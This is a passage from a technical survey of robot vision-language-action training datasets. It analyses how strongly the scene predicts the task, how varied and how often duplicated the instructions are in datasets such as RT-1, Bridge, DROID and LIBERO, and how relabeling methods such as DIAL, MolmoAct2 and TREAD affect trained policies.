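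The true figure for RT-1 could be much lower. An object lying on its side makes an instruction to place it upright more likely, and the operators rearranged the scene between recordings, perhaps to suit the next instruction. Rare tasks may also involve objects that identify them. *RT-H* adds 30,000 demonstrations of 24 more kinds of task, with large imbalances between them, and one of these tasks is opening a large glass jar of pistachios. If the jar is on the counter only when the robot has to open it, the image is enough to identify the task.

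BridgeData V2's operators swapped the objects after every 50 recordings, so its 50,365 human demonstrations come from roughly 1,000 sets of objects. If a typical set has five equally common tasks, the entropy of the task within a set is about 2.3 bits. If all 50 recordings show different tasks, it is 5.6 bits. Walke and colleagues do not report which case is closer to the truth.

DROID's software picked tasks at random from the operator's list for each scene, so the tasks on a list should be about equally common. A list of 20 tasks would then give an entropy of about 4.3 bits. Khazatsky and colleagues encouraged operators to choose scenes with multiple interesting tasks, but they do not report the typical list length. The software also sometimes prompted operators to add or remove objects. If each change counts as a new scene, the entropy could be lower than the full list would give, because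 some tasks are possible only while a particular object is present.

AgiBot World may be the easiest of the four to audit. In *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) drew three samples from it, one by scenario, one by task and one by individual recording. This required knowing the scenario and task of each recording, which would also be enough to count the tasks in each scenario. But their scenarios are as broad as "kitchen counter" or "dining table", and a counter can hold many sets of objects, each perhaps with a single task.

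At the other extreme, each LIBERO-Object scene has one task, and the CMU Stretch dataset consists of separate scenes with different tasks, according to Xing and colleagues. So some widely used benchmarks and smaller datasets do have one or a few tasks per scene. This is unproven for RT-1, BridgeData V2 and DROID, whose collection procedures suggest more tasks per scene.

### Why headline totals mislead

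The table gives a rough estimate of tasks per scene for five datasets by dividing one published total by another. For the last three, the scene and verb counts come from Khazatsky and colleagues, but the count of 744 instructions comes from the RT-1 developers.

| Dataset | Tasks | Scenes | Tasks divided by scenes | Scene entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, four suites | 40 | 30 | 1.3 | 0.880 bits |
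| RoboFollow, training set | 75 | 6 | 12.5 | 3.782 bits |
| DROID | 86 verbs | 564 | 0.15 | no figure found |
| BridgeData V2 | 82 verbs | 24 | 3.4 | no figure found |
| RT-1 | 744 instructions | 2 | 372 | no figure found |

DROID's ratio of 0.15 can't be the number of tasks per scene, because every scene has at least one task. The ratio is low because the same verbs recur in hundreds of scenes, but the division counts each verb only once. RT-1's ratio of 372 is misleadingly high because each "scene" is an entire workspace in which operators kept rearranging the objects. The scene counts are also uncertain. Khazatsky and colleagues count two scenes for RT-1 and seven for the RH20T dataset, while Walke and colleagues count three environments for RT-1 and 50 for RH20T.

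Even with consistent definitions, the ratio of tasks to scenes does not show how the tasks are spread. A dataset with 40 tasks and ten scenes has a ratio of 4 whether the tasks are spread evenly or concentrated in one scene. Assuming no task occurs in more than one scene, the scene entropy is 2 bits if each scene has four equally common tasks. If nine scenes have one task each and the tenth has the other 31, the entropy depends on how the demonstrations are distributed. With equal numbers per task, most of the demonstrations come from the tenth scene and the entropy is 3.84 bits. With equal numbers per scene, 90% of the demonstrations come from scenes with a single task, and the entropy is 0.50 bits.

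Real datasets spread demonstrations unevenly across scenes. DROID averages about 135 demonstrations per scene, but its 20 largest scenes have 7,362 in total, or about 368 each. These 20 are less than 4% of the scenes but supply nearly 10% of the demonstrations, so they would count for more in the scene entropy than in a simple average over scenes.

### How to compute the missing figures

Anyone with access to the recordings could estimate scene entropy for these datasets, but they would first have to decide which recordings show the same scene. DROID offers two possible groupings. Its software created a new scene number whenever an operator reported moving the robot or an external camera, which produced 2,080 numbers, so recordings of the same objects can have different numbers. Khazatsky and colleagues then merged these into 564 places, ignoring changes of objects and camera position, so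 one place can include recordings of entirely different objects. BridgeData V2's batches of 50 recordings are closer to what is needed, because the objects change only between batches.

Within a batch or a place, an auditor could group recordings by the objects visible in the first frame and their state, such as whether a drawer is open. The auditor should identify the objects from the image rather than the instruction, because an instruction usually mentions only the objects that matter for the task. Grouping by those objects alone would make the scene appear to determine the task even where it does not.

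The second step is to merge paraphrases, which would otherwise make the entropy too high. Merging different tasks would make it too low. Labeling each task by its verb alone would do this, for example, since *Lost in Reconstruction* (2026) finds that "move" and "put" are the main verbs in 65% of BridgeData V2 recordings. If an operator put five different foods in a pot equally often, the verb labels would give an entropy of 0 bits instead of 2.3. A label that combines the action, the object and the destination would avoid this. The merging method can be checked on DROID, where many recordings have two or three instructions by different annotators. A good method should usually assign all the instructions for one recording to the same task.

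Small samples also make entropy look lower than it is. A scene with a single recording always appears to have one task, even if operators could have performed many there. If 16 tasks are equally common in a scene, the true entropy is 4 bits, but estimates from task frequencies average about 3.8 bits with 50 recordings and only about 2.8 with ten. Fine groupings worsen this bias because they leave fewer recordings in each scene. *RoboFollow* avoids this problem in its own data because its designers chose the tasks for each scene and recorded 50 demonstrations of each task.

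To see how much of a low entropy estimate is due to small samples, an auditor could shuffle the task labels across all the recordings and recompute the entropy. Shuffling removes any real link between scene and task, so if the shuffled labels give almost the same value, the original estimate is not evidence of a link. The auditor could also estimate each task's probability from some of a scene's recordings, then score those probabilities on the remaining recordings by the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability given to the task that occurred. On average, this score is at least as high as the true entropy and the estimate from raw frequencies is too low, so reporting both would give a range that probably contains the true value.

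## How varied the instructions in public datasets are

Counting the tasks in a scene requires the images, but the instructions can be studied as plain text. In the most detailed study of this kind, Wanna and colleagues audited five datasets that developers use to train or test VLAs: RT-1, Bridge, Language Table, LIBERO and TacoPlay. TacoPlay contains play data, which are undirected recordings of an operator doing many things with coloured blocks, drawers and cabinets.

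For comparison, the audit also includes datasets with richer language. ALFRED has step-by-step instructions for household tasks, and SCOUT has transcripts of people directing a robot through a building. Three others, including Alpaca, contain requests used to train chatbots and similar models and involve no robot.

### Wording, meaning and sentence structure

The first group of measures concerns wording. Wanna and colleagues count distinct instructions and distinct words, and compare pairs of instructions for overlap. One overlap score, ROUGE-L, is based on the longest series of words that two sentences share in the same order, with gaps allowed. The RT-1 instructions "move coke can near water bottle" and "move rxbar blueberry near water bottle" share four of their six words in order, so they score 0.67. Wanna and colleagues also measure how much the compression program gzip shrinks each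 dataset's text, since repetitive text shrinks more.

To measure variety of meaning, they convert each instruction into a vector with a pretrained sentence encoder, which places sentences with similar meanings close together. They then count how many independent directions account for 95% of the variation among the vectors. For example, Bridge's annotators call an eggplant both "brinjal" and "brezzela". Swapping one word for the other adds to the vocabulary but should hardly change an instruction's vector, whereas an instruction to fold a cloth should have a very different vector.

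The third family concerns sentence structure. TacoPlay's "put the purple block on the table" and "slide the purple block to the left" call for different motions but follow the same grammatical pattern. Wanna and colleagues count such patterns and measure how similar the sentences' parse trees are. They also search the instructions for negation, conditions, repetition and multiple steps.

The table gives three measures of wording, one of meaning and one of sentence structure. Higher numbers mean more variety in the first three columns and less in the last two.

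| Dataset | Distinct instructions | Distinct words | Directions of meaning | Word overlap (ROUGE-L) | Parse-tree similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | 577 | 49 | 33 | 0.19 | 5.1% |
| Bridge | 11,693 | 1,189 | 125 | 0.15 | 3.7% |
| TacoPlay | 403 | 74 | 42 | 0.30 | 8.9% |
| Language Table | 127,370 | 928 | 86 | 0.29 | 9.2% |
| LIBERO | 112 | 79 | 34 | 0.38 | 12.2% |
| ALFRED | 126,005 | 2,627 | 159 | 0.21 | 5.7% |
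| SCOUT | 8,795 | 1,631 | 148 | 0.07 | 1.9% |
| Alpaca | 52,996 | 18,141 | 231 | 0.10 | 3.7% |

RT-1's vocabulary is small enough to fit in a short paragraph. It has six verbs (pick, place, move, open, close and knock), nearly all the other words name objects, colours, materials or positions, and "the" never occurs. Alpaca has 370 times as many distinct words, but its requests can be about anything, while a robot's instructions are limited to what it can reach. ALFRED is a fairer comparison, and its vocabulary is still more than twice the size of Bridge's, the largest of the five VLA datasets.

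A dataset can have many distinct instructions but little variety. Language Table has about eleven times as many distinct instructions as Bridge, but a smaller vocabulary and a narrower range of meanings. Its annotators could write thousands of different sentences about eight blocks, such as "slide the red star into the cube slightly". Wanna and colleagues find no dominant grammatical pattern in Language Table and recommend that developers use it more. Yet two instructions drawn from it at random have, on average, more similar parse trees than two from any other dataset in the table except LIBERO, probably because many of its sentences contain phrases like "the red star".

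The pairwise scores can also overstate variety. RT-1 appears slightly more varied than ALFRED in both word overlap and parse-tree similarity, but this is weak evidence of richer language because RT-1 uses only 49 distinct words. Its instructions are short and have no articles, so two that name different objects may have no words in common, even if both come from a small set of templates. ALFRED's longer sentences nearly always share a few common words.

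The range of meanings is a better guide to how varied the instructions are. Wanna and colleagues repeated that measurement with four encoders. RT-1, TacoPlay and LIBERO had 27 to 44 directions with every encoder, compared with 115 to 239 for Bridge and 159 to 406 for ALFRED.

### Negation, conditions and annotation errors

Negation and conditions are almost entirely missing from the robot datasets. RT-1, TacoPlay and LIBERO have none. Language Table has 127,370 instructions, of which 26 contain negation and six contain conditions. Training on these datasets therefore gives a policy almost no examples of words such as "don't" or "unless".

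Wanna and colleagues print examples of the 27 apparent negations and two apparent conditions in Bridge, and these examples are errors. The printed negations are annotators' complaints, such as "video frames not showing". In both conditions, "if" is a misspelling of "of", as in "the middle if the table". Wanna and colleagues acknowledge that such noise inflates the diversity scores. It also inflates Bridge's counts of distinct words and instructions, since a misspelled sentence counts as a new one.

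Instructions with several steps are more common. They make up 14% of RT-1's distinct instructions and 27% of Bridge's, and a typical one is "pick apple from top drawer and place on counter". Language Table's figure of 17% is less reliable. Wanna and colleagues labelled the larger datasets automatically and checked a sample against a human annotator's labels. For multi-step instructions in Language Table, agreement was only 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, partly because it was unclear whether "move X and Y" is one step or two.

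Wanna and colleagues count 959 multi-step instructions in LIBERO and describe them as particularly prominent there. LIBERO has only 112 distinct instructions, so the count must include repeats and cannot be compared with the counts for the other datasets.

### Timesteps counted as instructions

The audit's main finding is that fewer than 2% of the instructions in VLA datasets are distinct, compared with about 40% in SCOUT and 80% in ALFRED. For most of the VLA datasets, this percentage greatly understates how varied the instructions are across demonstrations, because it is calculated per timestep.

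Wanna and colleagues count over 3.7 million sentences in RT-1, which has only about 130,000 demonstrations. The extra sentences are repeats, because the public release stores the instruction again at every timestep, according to the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. A file of *dataset statistics* lists 3,786,400 timesteps in the release's 87,212 demonstrations, so an average demonstration contributes about 43 copies of one sentence.

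TacoPlay allows a more exact check. TensorFlow lists 3,242 recordings in the training portion, and Hugging Face's *taco_play*, a converted copy, averages 66 frames per recording. That gives 213,972 frames, which matches the audit's total of 214,000 sentences. For Bridge, TensorFlow lists 25,460 training demonstrations, so the audit's 864,000 sentences would mean about 34 timesteps per demonstration. This is close to the average of 36 in *BridgeData2 LeRobot v3*, a converted copy of BridgeData V2.

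LIBERO is the exception. Its total of 6,500 sentences equals 130 tasks times 50 demonstrations, so its percentage was already per demonstration.

The next table divides the distinct instructions by demonstrations instead. For Language Table, it uses the 442,226 demonstrations in the Open X-Embodiment release.

| Dataset | Distinct instructions | Share in the audit | Demonstrations | Share per demonstration | Demonstrations per instruction |
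|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | 577 | 0.02% | 87,212 | 0.66% | 151 |
| Bridge | 11,693 | 1.4% | 25,460 | 46% | 2.2 |
| TacoPlay | 403 | 0.2% | 3,242 | 12% | 8.0 |
| Language Table | 127,370 | 1.81% | 442,226 | 29% | 3.5 |
| LIBERO | 112 | 1.72% | 6,500 | 1.72% | 58 |

RT-1 and LIBERO are still very repetitive when measured by the share of distinct instructions per demonstration, but Bridge is much less so. In the audit, Bridge seems slightly more repetitive than LIBERO, but its share by this measure is about 27 times LIBERO's and also higher than SCOUT's. The claim that VLA datasets as a group are far more repetitive than other robotics datasets therefore does not hold for this measure.

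Wanna and colleagues attribute the duplication largely to operators recording many trials of the same command. That explains RT-1 well, where the average instruction has 151 demonstrations. But in Bridge the average is about two, so most of the duplicates are copies within a single recording.

The 46% for Bridge is an estimate, inflated by annotation errors and lowered by any demonstrations without an instruction. Wanna and colleagues call their version the original Bridge, but it can't be the 2021 release, which had only 7,200 demonstrations. The share is similarly high in the converted copy of BridgeData V2, which has 22,199 distinct task labels for 50,415 demonstrations, or 44%.

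The same copying probably distorts the compression results, where the gap between VLA datasets and the rest is widest. Gzip shrinks ALFRED's text about 6-fold and RT-1's 118-fold. A sentence repeated dozens of times in a row takes up almost no extra space once compressed, so the compression ratio should rise with the number of copies. The datasets follow this pattern: Language Table, with about 16 copies per demonstration, shrinks 57-fold, Bridge (34 copies) 65-fold, RT-1 (43) 118-fold, and TacoPlay (66) 159-fold. LIBERO, with 50 demonstrations per task, also fits, shrinking 135-fold. Templates also make text more compressible, and these figures cannot separate the two effects.

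Extra copies of an instruction don't change the counts of distinct instructions and words. These counts are also easier to interpret than any percentage. If RT-1's operators had recorded twice as many demonstrations of the same 577 instructions, the share of distinct instructions would have halved, even though the language was just as varied.

### Later measurements

*MolmoAct2 Action Reasoning Models for Real-World Deployment* (Fang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) reports 104 distinct instructions for the 39,350 demonstrations in BC-Z, a dataset of tabletop picking, placing and wiping. That is about one instruction for every 378 demonstrations (0.26%). By this ratio, BC-Z is more repetitive than RT-1.

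Before rewriting any labels, Fang and colleagues found 71,121 distinct ones in their robot training data, or 22% of the total. This implies about 323,000 labels in all, so they must have counted roughly one per demonstration rather than one per frame, since the DROID portion alone has 17.8 million frames. The percentage varies widely between sources, which include BC-Z, RT-1 and BridgeData V2. Some labels in recordings contributed by hobbyists and other users, such as "lerobot_test", count towards the total but are useless as instructions because they do not name a task.

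Fang and colleagues also recorded a new dataset for a two-armed robot, with 34,500 demonstrations of just over 28 tasks. That is roughly 1,200 demonstrations per task, so newer datasets can be highly repetitive too.

*Scalable Vision-Language-Action Model Pretraining* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2025) counts how often each word occurs instead of using percentages. The researchers built a training set of about a million short clips of human hands at work, with instructions written by GPT-4.1, and compared its nouns, verbs and adjectives with those in existing robot and human-hand datasets.

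Two indexes measure the variety of words in a dataset's instructions. The h-index is the largest number h such that at least h words occur at least h times each, and the i100-index is the number of words that occur at least 100 times. Misspellings have little effect on either index because each one is rare, such as "topwel", which one Bridge annotator wrote for "towel". Repetition alone cannot raise either index above the number of distinct words, so RT-1, with 49 words, could not exceed 49 however many demonstrations its operators recorded.

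The human-video dataset scored highest on both indexes. Its size explains some of the advantage, since more words reach 100 occurrences in a million instructions than in DROID's 76,000 recordings. The source of the instructions also matters, because GPT-4.1 may describe similar grasps with several verbs, while a robot operator following a template would always use "pick". So the result is good evidence of a wider vocabulary, but weaker evidence that people in the videos perform a correspondingly wider range of tasks.

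### Why instruction counts do not measure scene–task correlation

These measurements use only the text, as Wanna and colleagues note about their own, so they cannot show whether the image reveals the task. For example, LIBERO's Object and Goal suites have the same share of distinct instructions, ten for 500 demonstrations in each. But scene entropy is 0 bits for Object and 3.3 bits for Goal, because only the Goal tasks share a scene.

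Language Table is a larger example. Its vocabulary of 928 words is smaller than ALFRED's, and its sentences closely resemble one another. But the same eight blocks are on the board for every task, so a policy cannot tell which one to move just from which blocks are present. There are 56 ways to choose one block and push it towards another. If all 56 were equally common for any layout of the blocks, the scene entropy would be 5.8 bits, before counting instructions about directions or corners. The real value could be lower if operators had habits such as pushing blocks towards their nearest neighbours. Even so, a policy that ignored the instruction would often push the wrong block.

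Bridge's annotators wrote a new sentence for almost half of the demonstrations, but some of those sentences are paraphrases, which don't make the instruction any more useful for predicting the action.

Text audits also do not measure how repetitive instructions affect a trained policy. Wanna and colleagues suggest that a model may eventually ignore the instruction if it has only seen certain actions with certain objects, and they tabulate which verbs accompany which objects in RT-1. However, they trained no policies, and they note that the earlier studies they review do not isolate the effect of linguistic diversity on VLA performance either. Isolating that effect would require training the same policy on the same recordings with different sets of instructions.

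## How instructions are written, and what rewriting them changes

At least two teams have come close to that experiment by rewriting the instructions for existing recordings and retraining a policy on the relabeled recordings. Rewriting can add details the first writer left out, and what they left out depends on when they wrote and what they could see.

### Instructions fixed before recording

RT-1's instructions were written before the demonstrations were recorded. Brohan and colleagues define an instruction as a verb surrounded by one or more nouns, and they made most of their instructions by filling a few templates with object names. "Move [object] near [object]" accounts for 337 of the 744 instructions, or 45%. Nineteen objects would be enough to produce that many, since they form 342 ordered pairs. BC-Z also has a short list of about 100 tasks, which operators repeated many times.

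Each recording gets one planned instruction, which takes almost no effort because the same sentence is reused for hundreds of recordings. Spelling and object names are also consistent. If the operator departs from the plan, for example by picking up the wrong can, the instruction will be wrong unless someone checks the recording and corrects it.

A template also omits whatever distinguishes one performance of a task from another. If three cans of cola are on the counter, "pick coke can" is the correct label whichever can the operator takes.

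### Descriptions of finished recordings

Walke and colleagues had crowd workers describe each BridgeData V2 recording afterwards, rather than having operators name their tasks as they worked. They asked the workers to emphasise where any moved objects ended up. The workers could mention colours and positions that a task list would leave out, but they also introduced the misspellings and complaints that Wanna and colleagues found in Bridge.

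DROID uses both approaches. The operator's own task list prompts each recording, and Khazatsky and colleagues then provide up to three descriptions of it, each by a different crowd worker. A later supplement, which Fang and colleagues used, has three instructions for 95% of about 75,000 successful recordings. Writing these more than 210,000 sentences takes considerable labour, even at a minute each.

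In *Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation*, Nair, Mitchell and colleagues (2021) print the brief they gave their annotators. Their method, LOReL, uses 3,000 recordings of a robot learning by trial and error at a desk, so many of the recordings show no completed task. Two workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk described each recording after watching it from three viewpoints. Under the brief, they had to write a command that the robot had successfully completed. If the robot tried to pick up a marker and missed, they were to write something like "reach to the marker".

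This is a hindsight instruction, which describes what the robot did regardless of the intended task. The 6,000 descriptions include 1,699 distinct ones, but many differ only slightly. The two most common are "open the left drawer" and "open left drawer", and at least four mean that the robot reached for the marker.

Language Table's annotators also wrote hindsight instructions, but for short segments of long sessions. One session can therefore supply many labelled behaviours without anyone planning them. But the annotator has to decide where each behaviour starts and ends, which takes more work, and can get those boundaries wrong.

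### Instructions written by a model

Because human descriptions are expensive, some teams collect them for only a small part of a dataset and have a model label the rest. An early example is DIAL, from *Robotic Skill Acquisition via Instruction Augmentation with Vision-Language Models* (Xiao, Chan and colleagues, 2022). The team applied it to 80,000 demonstrations of 551 templated commands. Crowd workers wrote two descriptions for each of 2,800 demonstrations (3.5%). They saw only the first and last frames, so they could describe the result but not how the robot moved.

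Xiao and colleagues then trained CLIP to match pairs of first and last frames with these descriptions. The trained model ranked 18,719 candidate sentences for every recording, written by either the crowd workers or the language model GPT-3. DIAL therefore only selects sentences from an existing list. When people checked a sample, the top-ranked sentence was often accurate, but the twentieth was accurate only 20% of the time.

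Newer models can write the instruction themselves. For MolmoAct2, Fang and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-27B, an open vision-language model, the old instruction and 12 evenly spaced frames from each working camera. They asked it for a command covering all the robot's actions, with attention to the colour and position of objects. They also warned it that the arm may be pushing an object, and told it to mention a grasp only if the wrist camera shows one. Presumably the model tended to report grasps that never happened when it wasn't given this warning.

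To vary the wording, Fang and colleagues randomly drew a target length of 5 to 25 words for each recording's instruction, favoring shorter ones. The table gives the number of distinct instructions before and after rewriting, with their share of all instructions in brackets.

| Dataset | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| BC-Z | 104 (0.3%) | 9,981 (25%) |
| RT-1 | 598 (0.7%) | 16,729 (19%) |
| BridgeData V2 | 19,973 (37%) | 35,096 (66%) |
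| DROID | 49,623 (67%) | 55,905 (75%) |
| Hobbyists' recordings | 707 (1.5%) | 16,205 (34%) |
| MolmoAct2's two-armed robot | 34 (0.1%) | 11,448 (35%) |
| MolmoAct, the predecessor's dataset | 134 (1%) | 2,959 (28%) |
| All | 71,121 (22%) | 146,485 (46%) |

The datasets with crowd-written descriptions changed least. DROID gained only 13% more distinct instructions, while BC-Z ended up with 96 times as many as it started with.

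Part of this increase comes from the random lengths, because a model that has to describe the same grasp in 6 words and then in 15 will write two different sentences. Length cannot explain all of it, since 104 instructions at 21 possible lengths would give at most 2,184 sentences for BC-Z. The model must also have varied its wording at a given length, perhaps because the frames differed. The counts do not show how much of that variation describes real differences between recordings, or whether the wording is accurate.

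### What a description can add

Suppose operators pick up the left, middle and right cola cans equally often, and the scene has no other task. With the template "pick coke can", the instruction never changes, so it adds 0 bits of information about the action. If a describer instead writes "pick the can on the left", "in the middle" or "on the right", the instruction adds at most log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. The images and actions are unchanged, but an image-only policy can no longer match one that uses the instruction.

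Rewriting can therefore weaken a scene–task correlation without any new recordings, provided that the old labels had merged behaviours that really differed. There is a limit, because I(a; ℓ | v) equals H(a | v) minus H(a | v, ℓ), and new labels change only the second term. RT-1 divides each dimension of movement into 256 steps, and for discrete actions like these the second term cannot be negative, so

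I(a; ℓ | v) ≤ H(a | v).

The right side depends only on the images and the recorded actions. If every operator took the left can, adding "on the left" to the label would give a policy no more information about the action. To exceed the limit, a team needs different actions, either from new recordings or from a method such as *CAST* (2025), which generates new actions along with new instructions.

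Some added words do not help predict the action in their own scene but may help in others. "Pick the red apple" is no more informative than "pick the apple" if there is only one apple, but it gives the policy an example of what "red" refers to, which might be useful in a scene with a red block and a blue one.

### Rewriting with and without the image

Xiao and colleagues tested whether it matters that the rewriter can see the scene. They trained policies with RT-1's architecture on the original commands, crowd descriptions, and rewritten instructions from one of four methods. Two methods changed only the text, by substituting synonyms or having GPT-3 propose a replacement. A third added random noise to the numerical encoding of each sentence, and the fourth was DIAL. They then ran 80 trials of each policy on a real robot, using 60 instructions absent from training.

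| Rewriting method | Spatial instructions | Rephrased commands | New skills | All trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 60.0% | 15.4% | 42.5% |
| Random noise | 36.0% | 40.0% | 23.1% | 33.8% |
| Synonyms | 28.0% | 46.7% | 7.7% | 27.5% |
| GPT-3 replacements | 28.0% | 46.7% | 23.1% | 30.0% |
| DIAL | 68.0% | 66.7% | 30.8% | 60.0% |

DIAL's policy succeeded 14 more times than the policy without rewriting. Of those 14, 11 were on spatial instructions, such as picking up the can on the left, as one would expect from the example of the three cans. In a scene like that, the other policies repeated the same motion or chose a can at random. On rephrased commands, DIAL's policy succeeded only one more time than the policy without rewriting.

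Rewriting methods without access to the scene all did worse than no rewriting, even on rephrased commands, where they might have been expected to help. GPT-3's instructions may not have fit the recording, and a synonym can also change the meaning. With 80 trials per policy, DIAL's gain and the loss from synonyms are each about two standard errors, so their sizes are uncertain.

The human descriptions also had a large effect relative to their number. A policy trained only on the templated commands succeeded in 33.8% of trials. Adding crowd descriptions of 3.5% of the recordings raised this to 42.5%, while adding DIAL's labels instead raised it only to 36.7%. DIAL's labels helped much more when Xiao and colleagues added them to the crowd descriptions alone, raising success from 27.5% to 47.5%. Training on all three sets of labels gave the best result, 60%.

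### Accepting more wordings

Even a recent VLA can have trouble with unfamiliar phrasings of a familiar request, a problem that adding paraphrases to the training data is meant to solve. *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026) tests π0.5 on moving an apple to a pan, keeping the apple in the same place and varying only the instruction. The policy was less reliable when the instruction was paraphrased, too vague or too detailed. Because the test covers only one task, it doesn't show how common the problem is.

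A pretrained language model can supply some of this tolerance without any rewriting. In a simulated experiment, Nair and colleagues trained LOReL on program-generated instructions, then tested it with volunteers' creative rewordings, such as "spin nozzle left" for "turn faucet left". The success rate fell from 56% to 46%. When they trained the language network from scratch, the success rate fell from 40% to 21%. The pretrained network had already learned from ordinary text that "spin" and "turn" are similar, so LOReL did not have to learn this from robot data.

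More varied wording can also make learning harder. *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2026) trains policies with written comments on a robot's progress and movements. For a diffusion policy on a simulated box-closing task, a wordier version of the comments worked no better than shuffled ones. These comments are not task instructions, and a separate model predicts them while the robot is working, so the result may not apply to paraphrased task instructions. It is still a reason to test whether more varied wording helps.

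A policy may also recognise an instruction without acting on it. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, simple classifiers can identify the newly requested object from a policy's internal activity, yet the policy mostly goes to the object it was trained to pick up in that scene. Paraphrasing the original instruction would not correct this, because every paraphrase would name the original object.

### Dividing a recording into sub-tasks

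Another kind of rewriting labels the parts of a demonstration separately. In TREAD, which Kuramshin, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Task Robustness via Re-Labelling Vision-Action Robot Data*, introduce, Gemini 2.5 Pro does this in three steps:

1. It lists the likely sub-tasks from the first frame and the original instruction.
2. It watches the video and marks when each sub-task starts and ends.
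3. It rewrites each sub-task instruction in several ways, using the colours, shapes and positions of visible objects.

One LIBERO instruction is to put a white mug on a plate and a chocolate pudding to the left of the plate. TREAD divides the demonstration of this task into eight parts, beginning with "Grasp the white mug" and "Lift the white mug". Across the training set, it turned 82 combinations of scene and instruction into 146 sub-tasks. Kuramshin and colleagues labelled only five demonstrations per task because of limited resources.

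They then fine-tuned π0-FAST, which builds on a pretrained vision-language model, and Octo, a smaller policy that does not. They trained one version of each on the original recordings, one on the recordings plus the sub-task clips, and one on the recordings plus the clips with varied wording. One test reworded 14 familiar tasks, for example by shortening "close the bottom drawer of the cabinet" to "close the drawer". Another paired seven familiar instructions with scenes where they had never occurred in training. The table shows success rates for tasks with a single goal.

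| Test | Policy | Original recordings | With sub-tasks | With sub-tasks and varied wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded instruction | π0-FAST | 47% | 77% | 67% |
| Reworded instruction | Octo | 82% | 76% | 91% |
| Familiar instruction, new scene | π0-FAST | 28% | 31% | 34% |
| Familiar instruction, new scene | Octo | 7% | 27% | 22% |

Varied wording had no consistent effect. On reworded instructions, it raised Octo's score by 15 points compared with sub-tasks alone but lowered π0-FAST's by 10. Most of π0-FAST's improvement came from the sub-tasks, which is odd if unfamiliar phrasing was the difficulty. The standard errors are as high as 20 points, and no version had varied wording without sub-tasks.

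Octo's rise from 7% to 27% in new scenes is more relevant to scene–task correlations, because the policy must avoid repeating the task it learned in that scene. But π0-FAST barely improved on the same test. After training on sub-tasks, neither policy completed both goals of a two-goal task in a new scene, although both achieved one goal more often.

Kuramshin and colleagues also used test performance to choose when to stop training and how to mix the original recordings with the clips, so the reported gains may be too high. The mixture can matter as much as the rewriting. In their trials with Octo, changing the mixture raised the score on reworded single-goal tasks from 69% to 89% with the same varied instructions.

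Sub-tasks may also add less than their number suggests. The white mug's scene, counted as a single scene, now has eight labelled behaviours instead of one. But the robot reaches for the pudding only after the mug is on the plate, so a policy could infer the next sub-task from the mug's position and learn all eight without using the instruction. Sub-task labels make the instruction necessary only where demonstrations continue differently from similar states, for example if some operators moved the pudding first.

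Sub-task labels may still be useful for teaching a policy to respond to requests at different levels of detail. X Square Robot's *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a VLA whose training data have both a general instruction, such as "tidy up the desk", and instructions for individual sub-tasks, such as "throw it into the trash can". The policy receives one or the other at each training step. The developers also add paraphrases so that the policy depends less on exact wording.

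### Wrong and placeholder labels

Placeholder labels such as "Test run", which Fang and colleagues found in hobbyists' datasets, are worse than repetitive ones. If several users label different tasks "Test run", only the image can identify the task, so these recordings train a policy to infer the task from the scene.

Wrong labels have a similar effect. In a scene with four equally common tasks, a correct instruction provides 2 bits of information about the task. If 32% of the instructions instead name one of the other three tasks at random, the information falls to 0.59 bits. Using the instruction then helps the policy less, even though the scene is just as ambiguous.

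About 32% of DIAL's top-ranked labels were inaccurate, though not necessarily in this way, and policies trained with them still did better than policies trained without rewriting. Xiao and colleagues varied how many labels they kept. With ten per recording, or 800,000 in all, 57% were accurate and the policy succeeded in 35% of trials, worse than with no rewriting. The best policy succeeded in 60% of trials and used only the 38,516 labels in which the model was fairly confident, of which 69% were accurate. A stricter threshold raised accuracy to 76% but left only 17,013 labels, and the policy succeeded in 56% of trials. Accuracy and quantity changed together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects, but it gives little support for adding as many labels as possible.

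Removing bad recordings can help more than relabelling them. Nair and colleagues discarded recordings where annotators had written that the robot did nothing or that they could not tell what it was doing, which left about 1,600 of the 3,000. Keeping the discarded recordings lowered average success on five real-robot tasks from 66% to 26%, with ten trials per task. Their method, LOReL, uses the labels to train a classifier that judges whether the robot has completed an instruction, so a policy trained by imitation might be more or less sensitive to such recordings.

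A model that rewrites labels can also introduce new errors. In the mug and pudding example, TREAD labels the pudding a "small rectangular object", and its last label has the robot place it only "on the table", omitting that it should go to the left of the plate. One of the worked examples in TREAD's prompt contradicts itself, with the left plate in the task and the right plate in the sub-tasks. Mistakes about left and right are especially harmful because DIAL's rewriting helped most with spatial words.

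Fang and colleagues' prompt includes the old instruction, which helps the model when that instruction is correct but incomplete. If the old instruction is "Test run", the model has to rely on the frames. A plausible mistake, such as "pick the apple" on a recording of an orange, is riskier because the model may repeat the error in a longer and more convincing sentence. To check for this, the model could also label a sample of recordings without the old instruction, and a person could review those where the labels written with and without it name different objects.

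## Policies trained without any instruction

Better instructions can only improve a policy if using them helps it fit its training data. To test whether this holds for a dataset, researchers can train the same model twice, once normally and once with every instruction masked, and compare the results. Lian and colleagues did this on two simulated benchmarks and on real recordings. Their model adds an action expert in the style of Nvidia's robot model GR00T to Qwen3-VL-4B, an open vision-language model with about four billion parameters.

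A high score for the masked version proves that a policy can solve the benchmark from images, but it does not show what the normal version does with its instructions, because the two are trained separately. Lian and colleagues blur this distinction when they conclude from such comparisons that standard models often ignore language.

### Ten tasks in one scene

LIBERO gives the clearest result because its Goal suite is the only one that puts all ten tasks in one scene. In *Let It Be Simple*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also removed the instruction, but from a policy with 109 million active parameters, much smaller than the one Lian and colleagues used. They appear to have retrained it for each input they removed. The table shows success rates over 500 trials per suite.

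| Policy | Instruction | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lian and colleagues | yes | 97.8% | 98.8% | 97.4% | 92.0% |
| Lian and colleagues | no | 90.2% | 99.6% | 9.8% | 86.0% |
| Chen, Zhang and colleagues | yes | 96.4% | 99.6% | 96.8% | 85.2% |
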